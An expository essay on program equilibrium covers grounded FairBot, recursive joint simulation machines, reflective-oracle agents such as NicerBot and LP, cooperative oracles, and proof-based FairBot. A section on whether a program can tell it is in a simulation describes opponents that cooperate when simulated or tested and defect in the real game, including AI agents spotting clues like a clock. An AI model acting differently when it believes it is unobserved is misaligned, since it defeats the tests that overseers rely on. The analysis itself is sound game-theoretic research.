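Suppose two programmers both submit grounded FairBot with ε = 0.05. Each run draws a random number between 0 and 1 and cooperates outright if the number is below 0.05. For programmer 1's entry, one game might go like this:

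1. The real program draws 0.62, so it runs its opponent.
2. The simulated opponent draws 0.31, so it runs grounded FairBot.
3. That run draws 0.88, so it runs the opponent again.
4. That run draws 0.02 and cooperates without running anything.

Run 3 then returns C because run 4 did, run 2 returns C because run 3 did, and the real program cooperates. A chain of copies can end only when some run cooperates outright, and all the runs above it repeat that answer. Two grounded FairBots therefore cooperate with certainty, even though each randomises.

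The chain is still going after n runs with probability (1 − ε)ⁿ. For ε = 0.05 and n = 100 this is about 0.6%, and it shrinks towards zero as n grows, so the program halts with probability 1. The average chain length L satisfies L = 1 + (1 − ε)L, because the first run always happens and leads to another chain with probability 1 − ε. This gives L = 1/ε, or 20 runs for ε = 0.05. Programmer 2's entry starts its own chain, so a whole game takes 40 runs on average.

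The simulating maximiser could not halt because its run would have had to take longer than its copy's identical run. That argument doesn't apply here, because the runs draw separate random numbers, so one may stop at once while another goes on.

### Why the opponent should cooperate

Let q be the probability that an opponent cooperates when it plays grounded FairBot. Grounded FairBot cooperates outright with probability ε, and otherwise cooperates if the simulated opponent does, so its total probability of cooperating is ε + (1 − ε)q.

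In the payoff table, cooperating costs a player 1 and gives the other player 2. The opponent can therefore expect

1 + 2[ε + (1 − ε)q] − q = 1 + 2ε + q(1 − 2ε).

If ε is below 1/2, the opponent's expected payoff increases with q, so the opponent does best by always cooperating, which earns 2. With ε = 0.05, the formula becomes 1.1 + 0.9q, so an opponent that always defects gets 1.1. If ε is above 1/2, the opponent does best by defecting, because grounded FairBot then cooperates most of the time whatever the opponent does.

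Two grounded FairBots with ε below 1/2 are therefore a program equilibrium. The threshold depends on the payoffs, and it is 2/3 for the payoffs Oesterheld uses (4, 3, 1 and 0). The programmers can choose different values of ε, and one of them can even choose 0, because one grounded program is enough to end the chain of simulations. Extra spaces or a different layout don't matter either. Oesterheld also shows that grounded FairBot cooperates with programs that search for proofs of their opponent's cooperation. A variant called NicerBot consults an oracle instead of running its opponent.

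The cost of grounding is that DefectBot can exploit the program a fraction ε of the time. A smaller ε reduces this loss but lengthens the chain:

| ε | Average runs in a chain of copies | Grounded FairBot's payoff against DefectBot | DefectBot's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 2.5 | 0.6 | 1.8 |
| 0.05 | 20 | 0.95 | 1.1 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 0.99 | 1.02 |

Like CliqueBot, grounded FairBot is not a simple utility maximiser, and any maximising happens when the programmer chooses what to submit. But CooperateBot and grounded FairBot both get 2 against grounded FairBot, so a programmer who is sure of facing that opponent has no reason to prefer grounded FairBot, even though it is the safer program.

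### Tit for tat in a single game

*Tit for tat*, which did very well in Axelrod's tournaments, cooperates first and then copies the opponent's previous move. Oesterheld argues that grounded FairBot is the equivalent for a game played once. Cooperating outright corresponds to the first round, when there is nothing to copy yet, and running the opponent corresponds to looking up its last move.

The payoffs also match those of a repeated game that ends after each round with probability ε. In that game, a player who always defects against tit for tat gets 3 in the first round and 1 in every later round. The game lasts 1/ε rounds on average, so the first round makes up a fraction ε of the expected number of rounds. The average payoff per round is therefore 3ε + (1 − ε) = 1 + 2ε, the same as DefectBot gets against grounded FairBot.

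Other strategies for repeated games can become programs in the same way. In a game with several degrees of cooperation, for example, a strategy might always cooperate slightly more than the opponent just did, which could gradually lead to a better outcome. The program for a given strategy makes the strategy's opening move with probability ε. Otherwise, it simulates the opponent and responds to the result as the strategy would respond to the opponent's last move. Oesterheld proves that the program inherits properties of the strategy, such as how far an opponent can exploit it.

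This covers only strategies that depend on a single move by the opponent, which leaves out two that Filan gives. *Grim trigger* cooperates until the opponent defects and always defects afterwards, so it needs the whole history. *Win-stay, lose-switch* repeats its own last move if the opponent cooperated and changes it if the opponent defected, so it needs both players' last moves. A program could get this information only by running several simulations, which grounded FairBot cannot do without losing its guarantee of halting.

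### Why three players break the design

With three players, the obvious extension is to simulate both opponents. Each run then starts two more with probability 1 − ε, or 2 − 2ε new runs on average. For ε = 0.05 this is 1.9, so the tenth level of simulation has about 613 runs on average (1.9¹⁰), and the number keeps growing with each level.

An appendix to *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* shows that such a program may never halt. The program stops outright with probability ε. Otherwise it runs two simulations and halts only if both do, so its probability of halting, h, satisfies h = ε + (1 − ε)h². The solutions are 1 and ε/(1 − ε), and h is the smaller one when ε is below 1/2. With ε = 0.05, the program halts only about 5% of the time.

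In some games, a program only needs to simulate one opponent, chosen at random. Suppose each of three players can either give 1 to everyone, including themselves, or keep 2. A program that copies a random opponent then supports full cooperation if ε is at most 1/3. This works because defecting punishes every opponent at once, so it doesn't matter who defected first.

It fails when a program has to work out which player to punish. In another of the paper's examples, players 2 and 3 can each give everyone 3 or take 8 for themselves, and player 1 can only move 3 units from one of them to the other. If player 1's program simulates player 2 and gets a defection, player 2 may have defected first or may have been punishing player 3. One simulation cannot distinguish these cases, so the program cannot determine whom to punish.

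### Drawing the round in advance

The paper's solution is to decide how deep the simulations will go before starting any of them. Each program receives as input a long list r of random numbers between 0 and 1, and all its chance decisions depend on that list.

```
grounded_strategy(opponents, r):
    T = number of entries in r before the first one below ε
    for t = 1 to T:
        rest = r without its first (T + 1 - t) entries
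        run every program, itself included, with rest as its list
        record the actions as round t
    return strategy(recorded rounds)
```

Suppose ε = 0.05 and the list begins 0.62, 0.31, 0.88, 0.02. Three entries come before the first one below 0.05, so the program is in round 4 and has three earlier rounds to work out. For round 1, it deletes the first three entries and runs all the programs on the remaining list, which starts with 0.02. This puts them in the first round, so they make their opening moves. For round 2, it deletes the first two entries, so the list starts with 0.88, 0.02 and the programs have one earlier round. For round 3, it deletes only the first entry.

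Each simulation is of an earlier round than the run that started it, so the process must stop, however many opponents there are. The strategy now receives a complete history, so it can be grim trigger or can punish whichever player defected first. A simulated program cannot detect whether entries have been deleted from the front of its list, so it is like a player in a repeated game who doesn't know whether the current round is the last.

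Unless the program stores its results, it runs the same simulations many times. With three programs, working out T earlier rounds takes 4ᵀ − 1 simulations, which is 63 for three rounds and more than a million for ten, although each round contains only three different ones. The program still halts with probability 1, but its average running time is infinite when ε is small. If it stores its results, it needs only 9 simulations for three rounds and 30 for ten, and its average running time is finite.

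### What shared randomness makes possible

In the *correlated* version of the design, all the programs receive the same list, perhaps from a public source of random numbers. They therefore all have the same round number and the same history of earlier rounds. The real game is the last round of an imaginary repeated game, so results about repeated games apply.

The paper proves a folk theorem for this version. When ε is small enough, equilibria can reach any feasible payoffs that give every player more than their minimax payoff. More payoffs are feasible here than in Tennenholtz's theorem, because the programs can use the shared list as a joint coin toss. In Rubinstein's example, where players want to make the same choice but disagree about which, they can now average 1.5 each.

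The programs have to punish any program that uses private random numbers, even if it does nothing else wrong. Each simulation therefore returns a special symbol if the simulated program has read its private list. In Filan's interview, Oesterheld accepts that this rule can be awkward. A player might have a good reason to randomise privately, such as to choose a password, and in some games doing so would be harmless.

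Programmers also have to coordinate more closely than they do with the original grounded FairBot. If they choose different values of ε, the programs still halt but no longer play a single repeated game. Oesterheld describes this as a drawback that comes with the extra power.

Programmers without a public source of randomness could make their own. Each puts a random string of bits in their program, and the programs combine the strings into one seed and use it to generate the list. Nobody can bias the seed as long as somebody else chose theirs at random. But a finite seed can produce only finitely many lists, so there is a highest possible round. A program in that round could work out that it isn't in a simulation and safely defect.

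### Without shared randomness

In the *uncorrelated* version, each program has only its own list of random numbers, which it also passes to its simulations, so the programs simulate different histories. Oesterheld describes a game in which two players are supposed to punish a third, Alice, if she defects. One player's program simulates a history in which Alice defects and both other players punish her. The other player's program simulates a history in which everybody cooperates. In the real game, one program punishes Alice and the other does not.

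This matters most when a punishment works only if two players carry it out together. In the paper's main example, three pirates have 30 gold pieces and get 10 each if they all cooperate. A pirate who runs off with the gold gets 14. If two pirates hire a lawyer, an equal split is enforced whatever the third does, and everyone gets 9 after the fee. If only one pirate hires a lawyer, the lawyer cannot stop a thief.

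Suppose pirate 1's program steals with probability 3/4. It can randomise so that the other two pirates each catch it with probability at most 3/4, independently of each other and of what it really does. If each hires a lawyer when the simulation shows a theft, both hire one with probability 9/16, in which case pirate 1 gets 9. Pirate 1 averages 13 in the remaining 7/16 of cases, so its overall average is 10.75, which is better than the 10 it would get by cooperating. If the others punish by stealing instead, pirate 1 still averages about 10.66.

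Other designs have this problem too. The paper proves that, without shared randomness, programs that work purely by simulation can't sustain full cooperation among the pirates, provided they don't punish opponents by refusing to halt. Tennenholtz's programs, which compare text, can sustain it without shared randomness.

The prisoner's dilemma studied here doesn't have this problem, because each player's payoff is the sum of one part that depends on their own action and another that depends on the opponent's. It therefore makes no difference whether the two actions are correlated. For games with this property, the paper proves that the uncorrelated programs can reach all payoffs that are feasible without a joint coin toss and better than minimax for every player. Two copies playing for payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0 therefore don't need a common source of random numbers.

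Sometimes it works better for only one program to simulate the other. In one trust game, player 1 can keep $3 or send it to player 2, which doubles it to $6. Player 2 then either keeps everything or returns $4. The uncorrelated programs cannot make "send, then return" an equilibrium. But player 2 can submit a program that always returns the $4, and player 1 can submit one that simulates player 2's program twice and sends the money only if it returns the $4 both times.

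The second simulation is essential because, with only one, player 2 could raise their average from $2 to $2.25 by switching to a program that is greedy a quarter of the time. The same program would average about $1.69 against two simulations. Player 1's program can safely run any number of simulations, because player 2's program never simulates anything in return.

### Simulating the whole game together

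A single device could simulate both programs, instead of each program simulating the other. In *Recursive Joint Simulation in Games*, Kovarik, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) imagine a machine that simulates two AI agents playing against each other and shows the real agents the result before they choose.

With only one level of simulation, mutual defection is still the only equilibrium outcome. If the simulated agents have no simulation machine of their own, any agent that is shown a simulation can conclude that it is itself real. Nothing it does now can affect its opponent, so it should defect.

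The machine therefore has to be recursive. The simulated agents watch a simulation too, and so do the agents inside that one. At each level there is a small chance, say 1%, that the machine does not run another simulation and the agents have to act immediately. The agents one level up see those actions and then choose their own, and so on up to the real agents. Only the real agents' choices determine the payoffs.

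The nested simulations are like a repeated game in reverse. The deepest simulation starts last but finishes first, so it corresponds to round 1, and the real game is the final round. Kovarik and colleagues prove that any pair of strategies has the same expected payoffs here as in an infinitely repeated game in which each round counts for slightly less than the one before. The folk theorem for repeated games therefore applies here too, for any number of players.

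Suppose both agents follow grim trigger, and an agent that has seen only cooperation considers defecting for good. There is a 1% chance that it is in the real game, where defecting would earn 3 with the payoffs used here. There is a 99% chance that it is in a simulation, in which case the agents in the real game will have watched it defect, so both will defect and earn 1. Defecting is therefore worth 0.01 × 3 + 0.99 × 1 = 1.02, while continuing to cooperate is worth 2.

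Philosophers disagree about how to assign such probabilities. In the Sleeping Beauty problem, for example, someone wakes once or twice with no memory of any earlier waking and has to say how likely each case is. Kovarik and colleagues show that most of the competing methods agree in the simulation game, because by the time an agent has to choose, it has seen how many simulations are below it, and it never faces the same choice twice in one game.

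An agent has an ordinary causal reason to cooperate, because its action in a simulation can change what the real opponent does. Kovarik and colleagues contrast this with Hofstadter's superrationality, which relies on a link between two choices when neither affects the other. An agent that cares only about its own payoff, and judges actions only by their effects, can therefore cooperate if it takes seriously the chance that it is in a simulation. Cooperation isn't guaranteed, though, because mutual defection is also an equilibrium. So are unfair arrangements, such as one in which an agent must accept its opponent's defection whenever the number of simulations below it is divisible by 10.

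Agents would stop cooperating if they knew of a limit on the number of simulations. Suppose the machine never runs more than three levels. Agents who have watched three simulations can conclude that they are real, so they defect. Agents who have watched two can predict this, so they gain nothing by cooperating, and the same reasoning applies down to agents who have watched none. The chance of refusal at each level helps only if another level is always possible.

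The correlated programs are in effect a version of this machine that the players run themselves. In Grounded FairBot, which is less similar to the machine, each program simulates the other separately.

### Is it too slow?

Grounded FairBot with ε = 0.01 needs 100 runs on average to compute that it should cooperate with its copy. Filan finds this wasteful, and Oesterheld largely agrees, since most of the back-and-forth does nothing. Oesterheld suggests a compiler that analyses both programs before running them and could sample the length of the chain directly, without making the calls. With two grounded FairBots it could skip even that, because the chain starts from C and every run repeats the previous answer. The compiler would only need to recognise a particular pattern, as ordinary compilers do when they optimise code.

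A clever compiler on one side does not help if the opponent's time limit is too short. A forum post, *A failed solution to open-source game theory*, describes BudgetBot, which simulates its opponent for up to a second and copies the resulting move, or defects if the simulation hasn't finished. BudgetBot can time out against grounded FairBot, which then copies the defection when it simulates BudgetBot. Both can therefore defect even though both would cooperate given enough time. The post points out that any program with limited resources can fail in this way, whether it simulates or analyses its opponent.

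### Should it cooperate with CooperateBot?

Grounded FairBot scores 2 against CooperateBot, but it could score 3 by defecting. Filan thinks this is a defect because most things in the world are not strategic, and a program that treats a water bottle as a partner in cooperation will go wrong. Real tournaments also contain badly written programs that a good entry ought to exploit.

Oesterheld replies that an opponent that looks like CooperateBot may be part of a larger plan. A programmer could choose at random from a list of programs. The first is CooperateBot, the second cooperates only with programs that cooperate with the first, the third cooperates only with programs that cooperate with the second, and so on. Defecting against CooperateBot would earn an extra unit whenever it came up, but would also make the second program defect. How to treat CooperateBot depends on who is likely to have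 submitted it. Oesterheld would be wary of defecting against it if the other entrants were experts in program equilibrium. In an ordinary tournament, where perhaps 30% of the entries might do nothing useful, it makes sense to exploit those entries.

Tit for tat also cooperates with unconditional cooperators, and people generally regard it as a reasonable strategy. In a repeated game, though, a player can defect once to see whether the opponent reacts, which a program that plays only once cannot do. The program could start with a special check, such as defecting against any program that never looks at its opponent's code, but Oesterheld considers this a trick. The general question is whether the opponent would still cooperate if this program defected, which is hard to pose when the program's code already determines that it will cooperate.

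### Can a program tell that it is in a simulation?

All these designs fail against an opponent that cooperates in simulations and defects in the real game. Grounded FairBot would copy the simulated cooperation and get 0, and its opponent would get 3.

*A failed solution to open-source game theory* considers a program that cooperates if its opponent cooperates with CooperateBot. An opponent can exploit this by checking whether the program it faces ignores its input, as CooperateBot does, and cooperating only if so. It then passes the test but defects against the program running the test. According to the post, an opponent can always distinguish a test against some other, simpler program from the real game. Grounded FairBot avoids this weakness by simulating the opponent against grounded FairBot itself.

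Even so, a program might find other clues, such as the time on the computer's clock. Kovarik and colleagues split this into two questions, the first of which is whether indistinguishable simulations are possible at all. This is controversial for people, partly because some philosophers doubt that anyone could simulate consciousness. It is much easier to settle for an AI agent, because everything the agent perceives reaches it as a stream of bits, and a simulation can supply the same stream.

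Whether anyone can build such a simulation in practice depends on the task. In one of their examples, Alice and Bob are each willing to give a lot to a charity if the other does. Both authorise Cecile to donate up to $100,000 for them, and each gives her a program that turns a list of simulated donations into a real one. Cecile runs the recursive simulation on her own computer. The programs receive only numbers, so if her computer is secure, they cannot detect which run decides the donation.

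If the agents had to donate the money themselves from Alice's and Bob's online bank accounts, Cecile would need to build convincing replicas of the banks' systems. Kovarik and colleagues expect this to get much harder as an agent has more contact with the outside world, and they leave open how far designers can overcome the difficulty.

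## What if each program could predict the other perfectly?

Grounded FairBot predicts its opponent by running it, which takes time and makes some of its cooperation random. We can instead suppose that prediction takes no time and never fails. *Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) describes an idealised device that answers questions about what programs do, including programs that consult the device. Nobody could build one exactly, but we can use the idea to see which problems would remain if prediction were perfect.

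### How a reflective oracle works

The programs in this setting can toss coins and can put questions to an oracle, O. Each question names a program M and a probability p, and asks whether M outputs 1 with probability greater than p. The oracle answers 1 for yes and 0 for no. It is *reflective* if it follows three rules for every program that halts:

- If M outputs 1 with probability greater than p, O answers 1.
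- If M outputs 1 with probability less than p, O answers 0.
- If the probability is exactly p, O may answer at random, with any odds.

If an output of 1 means "cooperate", a program can use the oracle to estimate how likely its opponent is to cooperate. It checks whether the probability is above 1/2, then, depending on the answer, whether it is above 1/4 or 3/4, and so on, halving the range each time. Ten queries narrow the probability down to within about 0.001. The program passes its opponent's code to the oracle instead of running it, so there is no infinite regress.

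A perfect predictor, or oracle, can handle a program that asks what it is about to do and then does the opposite, provided the oracle may sometimes answer at random. Fallenstein and colleagues give the example of a program, here called Liar, that returns 1 − O(Liar, 1/2), where O(Liar, 1/2) is 1 if the oracle answers that Liar outputs 1 with probability above 1/2, and 0 if it answers that Liar does not. Suppose the oracle answers 1 with probability x, so that Liar outputs 1 with probability 1 − x. If 1 − x were above 1/2, the oracle would have to answer 1 every time, and Liar would never output 1. If 1 − x were below 1/2, the oracle would have to answer 0 every time, and Liar would always output 1. Both cases are contradictory, so x must be 1/2, and Liar outputs 1 exactly half the time. The oracle may randomise here because Liar's probability of outputting 1 exactly equals the threshold in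 the question, which is the only case where randomising is allowed. If the threshold is 0.4 instead, the oracle correctly answers that Liar's probability is above it.

Fallenstein and colleagues proved that an oracle can follow these rules for all programs at once. Later definitions also cover programs that might not halt. In *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* (2026), the oracle divides the probability that a program runs forever between the two outputs. If a program outputs 1 with probability 0.3, outputs 0 with probability 0.5 and otherwise runs forever, the oracle may use any figure from 0.3 to 0.5 as the probability of a 1, as long as it always uses the same one.

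### What a real computer could do

No ordinary program can work out a reflective oracle's answers. If one could, a new version of Liar could calculate what the oracle would say about it, instead of asking, and then do the opposite. This version would involve no chance, so the oracle would have to give a definite answer about it, and that answer would be wrong.

However, Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016) proved in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* that some reflective oracle is *limit computable*. This means that a program can keep revising its estimates of the oracle's answers, and the estimates converge on the right ones, but nobody can tell at any given moment how close they are.

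Their method starts with a short list of questions and a coarse grid of possible answers. It runs each program on the list for a few steps and rejects any set of answers that the results contradict. Then it lengthens the list, refines the grid and runs the programs for longer, going back whenever it reaches a dead end. The search is far too slow to be practical, but it shows that the oracle is closer to what real computers can do than its definition suggests.

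### Perfect prediction does not prevent defection

Fallenstein and colleagues also wrote a utility maximiser that uses the oracle. With the payoffs used here, it looks like this:

```
oracle_maximiser(opponent):
    return O(compare, 1/2)             # 1 = cooperate, 0 = defect

compare():
    value_C = payoff from cooperating against opponent's action
    value_D = payoff from defecting against opponent's action
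    output 1 with probability (1 + (value_C - value_D)/3) / 2
```

The subprogram `compare` turns a difference in payoffs into a probability. If cooperating had the higher average payoff, `compare` would output 1 more than half the time, the oracle would return 1, and the program would cooperate. In the prisoner's dilemma, the average payoff from cooperating is always one unit lower, so `compare` outputs 1 with probability (1 − 1/3)/2 = 1/3. The oracle therefore returns 0, and the program defects.

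Its copy does the same, and each gets 1. This time both programs halt after a single question, and each predicts the other exactly. The oracle also guarantees that copies with the same input have the same probability of cooperating, since a question about one is a question about the other. But `compare` varies only the program's own action, so this guarantee doesn't change the result.

Fallenstein and colleagues proved more generally that when maximisers of this kind play any game with finitely many players and actions, their probabilities of choosing each action form a Nash equilibrium if and only if the oracle's answers about them are correct. In matching pennies, where one player wins if two coins match and the other wins if they differ, each program therefore plays heads half the time, using the oracle's randomness. In the prisoner's dilemma the only equilibrium is mutual defection, so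 the oracle's answers can be correct only if both programs defect.

The oracle removes the simulating maximiser's regress completely and the copies still defect, so the best-response step is enough to cause defection by itself.

### Matching the opponent

Suppose we replace the best-response step with a rule to cooperate with the same probability as the opponent. A program can follow this rule by choosing a random threshold between 0 and 1 and cooperating if the opponent's probability of cooperating is above it. If the opponent cooperates 70% of the time, the program will also cooperate 70% of the time.

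DefectBot can't exploit this program, because the program never cooperates with it. Against a copy, though, the rule requires only that both copies cooperate with the same probability. Any probability p from 0 to 1 satisfies this, so the oracle's prediction comes true whether it is certain cooperation, certain defection or a 37% chance of cooperation. Each copy's expected payoff is 1 + p, which ranges from 1 to 2.

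The oracle keeps two matching programs from running each other forever, but their code doesn't determine which of the consistent predictions they reach. Something else has to select full cooperation, and researchers have tried changing both the programs and the oracle to achieve this.

### NicerBot

The simplest change is to make the program slightly more likely to cooperate than its opponent. NicerBot is grounded FairBot with an oracle in place of the simulation. It cooperates outright with probability ε, and otherwise cooperates with the same probability that the oracle gives for its opponent cooperating.

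For two copies, the common probability p of cooperating must satisfy p = ε + (1 − ε)p. This simplifies to εp = ε, so the small bias ε leaves full cooperation (p = 1) as the only consistent prediction. The opponent has the same incentives as against grounded FairBot, so two NicerBots with ε below 1/2 form a program equilibrium.

In some descriptions, NicerBot instead *adds* ε to the predicted probability, up to a maximum of 1. Two copies of this version also cooperate for certain, because no probability below 1 equals itself plus ε. But this version is not a best response to itself, because an opponent can cooperate slightly less often and still get full cooperation. With ε = 0.05, an opponent that cooperates 95% of the time has an expected payoff of 2.05, compared with 2 for always cooperating, while NicerBot's payoff falls to 1.9.

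The mixing version can't be exploited this way. If an opponent cooperates 95% of the time, NicerBot cooperates only 95.25% of the time, and the opponent earns 1.955. An opponent that tries to stay five percentage points below NicerBot's own probability does much worse, earning 1.1. Lowering either program's probability lowers the other's, and the only consistent prediction is that the opponent never cooperates and NicerBot cooperates 5% of the time.

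Both versions lose a little to DefectBot. According to a comment on *Cooperative Oracles*, a series of forum posts from 2017, the work began as a search for a better agent, one that cooperates with itself whichever reflective oracle it uses and that nobody can exploit, even by ε. No program that considers only its opponent's probability of cooperating can meet both conditions. To avoid any loss to DefectBot, it must never cooperate when that probability is 0. But then "both defect" is a consistent prediction for two copies, and some oracle will make it.

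### Looking for joint improvements

A more elaborate program, LP (short for "locally Pareto"), queries the oracle about its own behaviour as well as its opponent's. An outcome is *Pareto optimal* if no other outcome would be better for one player without being worse for another. LP checks whether some small change in both players' probabilities would benefit them both. If so, it makes its part of the change with a small probability ε, and otherwise acts as predicted.

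Suppose the oracle predicts that two copies of LP will each cooperate 60% of the time. Both would gain from cooperating slightly more, so with ε = 0.05 each actually cooperates with probability 0.95 × 0.6 + 0.05 = 0.62. The prediction was wrong, so a reflective oracle could not have made it. Predictions can be consistent only where no joint improvement remains, which in the prisoner's dilemma means that at least one player always cooperates. Exact copies have equal probabilities, so both must cooperate. (LP can measure probabilities only approximately, so all these results hold to within a small error.)

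Two versions of LP that differ in some detail need not cooperate with equal probability. One could always cooperate while the other rarely does, since that outcome is also Pareto optimal. Against DefectBot, LP gets the worst possible payoff. The only Pareto-optimal outcome available is for LP to cooperate every time, which gives LP 0 and DefectBot 3.

As a safeguard, the non-exploitable version defects if the prediction would leave it with less than 1, the payoff it can guarantee by defecting. This reduces its cooperation with DefectBot to almost nothing. Two such agents with different code still reach a Pareto-optimal outcome, and each now gets at least 1. But their payoffs can remain very unequal, with 1 for one agent and 2.5 for the other.

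An agent could try to get more by refusing to accept less than 2. This works against LP, but when two such agents meet, mutual defection becomes a consistent prediction again. Each expects less than 2, so it defects, and both get 1. A less rigid demand can avoid this, but two agents that each demand too large a share still end up defecting, so becoming tougher on some opponents makes an agent do worse against others.

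LP also considers only small changes. In the stag hunt, two hunters do best if both hunt a stag, but a hunter who tries it alone gets nothing, while hunting hares is safe. If both are hunting hares, they do worse if each becomes slightly more likely to hunt the stag. Two LPs can therefore keep hunting hares, even though both would benefit from switching completely to the stag.

### Choosing the oracle instead

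Another approach keeps the matching programs and changes the oracle. Many oracles satisfy the definition of a reflective oracle, and when several predictions are consistent, they differ in which one they make. The *cooperative oracles introduction*, which opens the 2017 series, proposes using an oracle that selects Pareto-optimal outcomes. For two matching programs this means p = 1, because any lower probability leaves both worse off.

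*Cooperative Oracles* extends this to programs with different standards of fairness. Each program specifies a set of outcomes that it does not count as exploitation, and the oracle selects a Pareto-optimal outcome from those acceptable to every program. The sets must meet a continuity condition, which guarantees that at least one such outcome exists.

In one example, each player thinks it should cooperate only 90% of the time while the other always cooperates. With the payoffs used here, each asks for 2.1 and offers the other 1.8. They can't both get 2.1, but neither refuses outright to accept less. For every unit that a player falls short of 2.1, it wants the other to fall a further 0.1 below 1.8. The best outcome that both accept is for each to cooperate about 77% of the time, which gives each about 1.77. By disagreeing, they lose only some of the gains from cooperation, whereas two CliqueBots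 that differ by a single space lose all of them.

However, the selection rule no longer selects p = 1 if we add a jailer who has no moves in the game but wants both prisoners to do badly. Any change that helps the prisoners makes the jailer worse off, so every level of cooperation is Pareto optimal. Such conflicts do arise, because a single oracle serves every possible program, and for each program there is another with exactly the opposite preferences.

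The proposed repair, *stratified* Pareto optimality, takes into account whose behaviour depends on whose. The prisoners' programs make queries about each other but never about the jailer. The oracle therefore settles the prisoners' game first, using only their preferences, and both cooperate. It then treats that result as fixed when it considers the jailer.

A commenter on the *Cooperative Oracles* post that introduced this repair found a counterexample. Suppose the jailer must give a ten-billionth of a unit of utility to one of the prisoners and can choose which. Everybody's payoff then depends on everybody's actions, so the jailer's preferences count in full and every level of cooperation is acceptable again. It seems obvious that the prisoners should ignore something so small, but the definition doesn't allow for degrees of dependence. The post's author agreed and said the group had not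 worked out how to handle this. Garrabrant, who wrote the series with three collaborators, later said he did not intend to return to the subject. But *Distributed Cooperation*, a later post by someone else, reports a procedure for finding the outcomes that a cooperative oracle would select.

Even a perfect cooperative oracle could not make two best-responding programs cooperate. The oracle is limited to predictions that would come true, and for these programs the only such prediction is that both defect. The table shows each program's payoff against three opponents. "Copy" means an exact copy, and the figures for the LP agents are approximate.

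| Program | Against its copy | Against DefectBot | Against CooperateBot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best response | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Matching, any reflective oracle | 1 to 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Matching, cooperative oracle | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| NicerBot (either version) | 2 | 1 − ε | 2 |
| LP | 2 | 0 | 2 to 3 |
| Non-exploitable LP | 2 | 1 | 2 to 3 |

None of the programs that cooperate with their copies is a simple utility maximiser. Given the correct prediction that its copy will cooperate, each passes up the extra unit it could get by defecting. With NicerBot, as with grounded FairBot, only the programmer maximises. With cooperative oracles, the oracle does part of the maximising. The matching program doesn't use payoffs, but the oracle uses each program's payoffs to choose between predictions. The *cooperative oracles introduction* suggests that the utility function might appear only as a comment in the program's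 source code.

### Players who have to learn

So far the programs have known exactly whom they are playing. Leike and colleagues used reflective oracles to study players who don't know their opponents' strategies and learn about them over an endless series of games. Each player starts with a *prior*, which assigns a probability to every strategy the opponent might be using, and updates it after each game. The player then chooses the action with the highest expected total payoff, with later games counting for less.

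The economists Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved in 1993 that such players come to play an approximate Nash equilibrium of the repeated game, provided each gives positive probability to the strategies the others actually use. This condition, known as a *grain of truth*, is hard to meet because the best response to a set of strategies is often more complicated than any strategy in the set. A player who considers only that set will then give zero probability to an opponent who reasons the same way.

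Suppose each player in a repeated prisoner's dilemma considers only grim trigger and variants of it that start defecting in a set round even if the opponent never has. Whatever the player's prior over these strategies, the best response is another of the same kind, so the players' priors can contain a grain of truth. Leike and colleagues note that two such players either cooperate forever or, after some finite time, both defect forever. Which happens depends on their priors. A player who thinks the opponent will very probably defect in round 10 may defect in round 9, and two copies with that prior would both do so. Adding tit for tat to the strategies considered breaks the example, because the best response may no longer be among them.

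Reflective oracles allow a far larger set. Leike and colleagues considered all the strategies that a program with access to a particular reflective oracle could carry out. This set includes every ordinary computable strategy and the best responses to any reasonable prior over the set. Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2024) said in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* that the 2016 paper had not fully solved Kalai and Lehrer's original problem. They supplied the missing proof that in a known repeated game, players with suitable priors over this set eventually play very nearly as they would in an approximate equilibrium.

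Learning can fail if the players don't know what game they are in. In Leike and colleagues' example, one player in repeated matching pennies always plays heads, while the other repeats heads, heads, tails. The first wins only a third of the time and could win every round by playing the opposite of the second player's pattern. But each player starts with a prior on which any departure from its routine will very probably lead to a payoff of zero forever, so neither experiments. Players can avoid this problem with *Thompson sampling*, in which they repeatedly pick a hypothesis at random, weighted by how likely they think each one is, and act for a while as if it were true. Leike and colleagues proved that players who do this converge on approximate equilibria even in unknown games.

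In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, though, permanent defection can be an equilibrium. When these players do cooperate, they do so because defecting now would lower their payoffs in later rounds, and they have no such motive in a single game. The agents that Meulemans and colleagues describe also rely on reflective oracles, but they predict their own actions together with everyone else's. They can cooperate with a copy in a single game by treating their own choice as evidence of what the copy will choose.

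All these results require the players to share a reflective oracle, since different oracles can make different predictions about the same programs. Wyeth and colleagues find this assumption hard to justify for people in general. They speculate that it might be reasonable for members of a common culture or for parts of a single mind.

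## How can a program cooperate by proving that its opponent will?

A program can sometimes find out what its opponent will do without running it or consulting an oracle, by finding a mathematical proof about the opponent's code. The simplest program of this kind is the proof-based FairBot, which Barasz and colleagues define as follows:

```
fairbot(opponent):
    if there is a proof that opponent(fairbot) = C: return C
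    else: return D
```

From here on, "FairBot" means this program, not grounded FairBot. Vladimir Slepnev first showed, in an unpublished draft, that two FairBots cooperate.

### What counts as a proof

A formal system has a precise language, a list of axioms, and a few rules for deriving new statements from old ones. A proof is a finite list of statements, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier statements by one of the rules. Checking a proof takes no insight, so a program can do it line by line. It can also search for proofs by generating every possible text in order of length and checking each one.

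FairBot uses Peano arithmetic (PA), a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers. PA can only express statements about numbers, but we can encode any program as a number, so a claim like "this program outputs C on that input" becomes a claim about numbers. For example, PA has a short proof that CooperateBot cooperates with FairBot, because CooperateBot's code has only one instruction.

Proofs are texts too, so we can encode them as numbers. We can then express "PA has a proof of S" in PA's own language, and logicians write this statement as □S. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, stresses the difference between □S, which can appear inside a PA proof, and the observation, made from outside PA, that PA proves S. A system is *sound* if everything it proves is true.

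### Why one would expect two FairBots to defect

Each FairBot cooperates only after finding a proof that the other cooperates, and neither has an instruction to go first. A proof that one FairBot cooperates would apparently have to show that it finds a proof about the other, which would have to show that the other finds a proof about the first, and so on. No finite proof could contain all these steps, so it seems that both searches should fail and both programs should defect.

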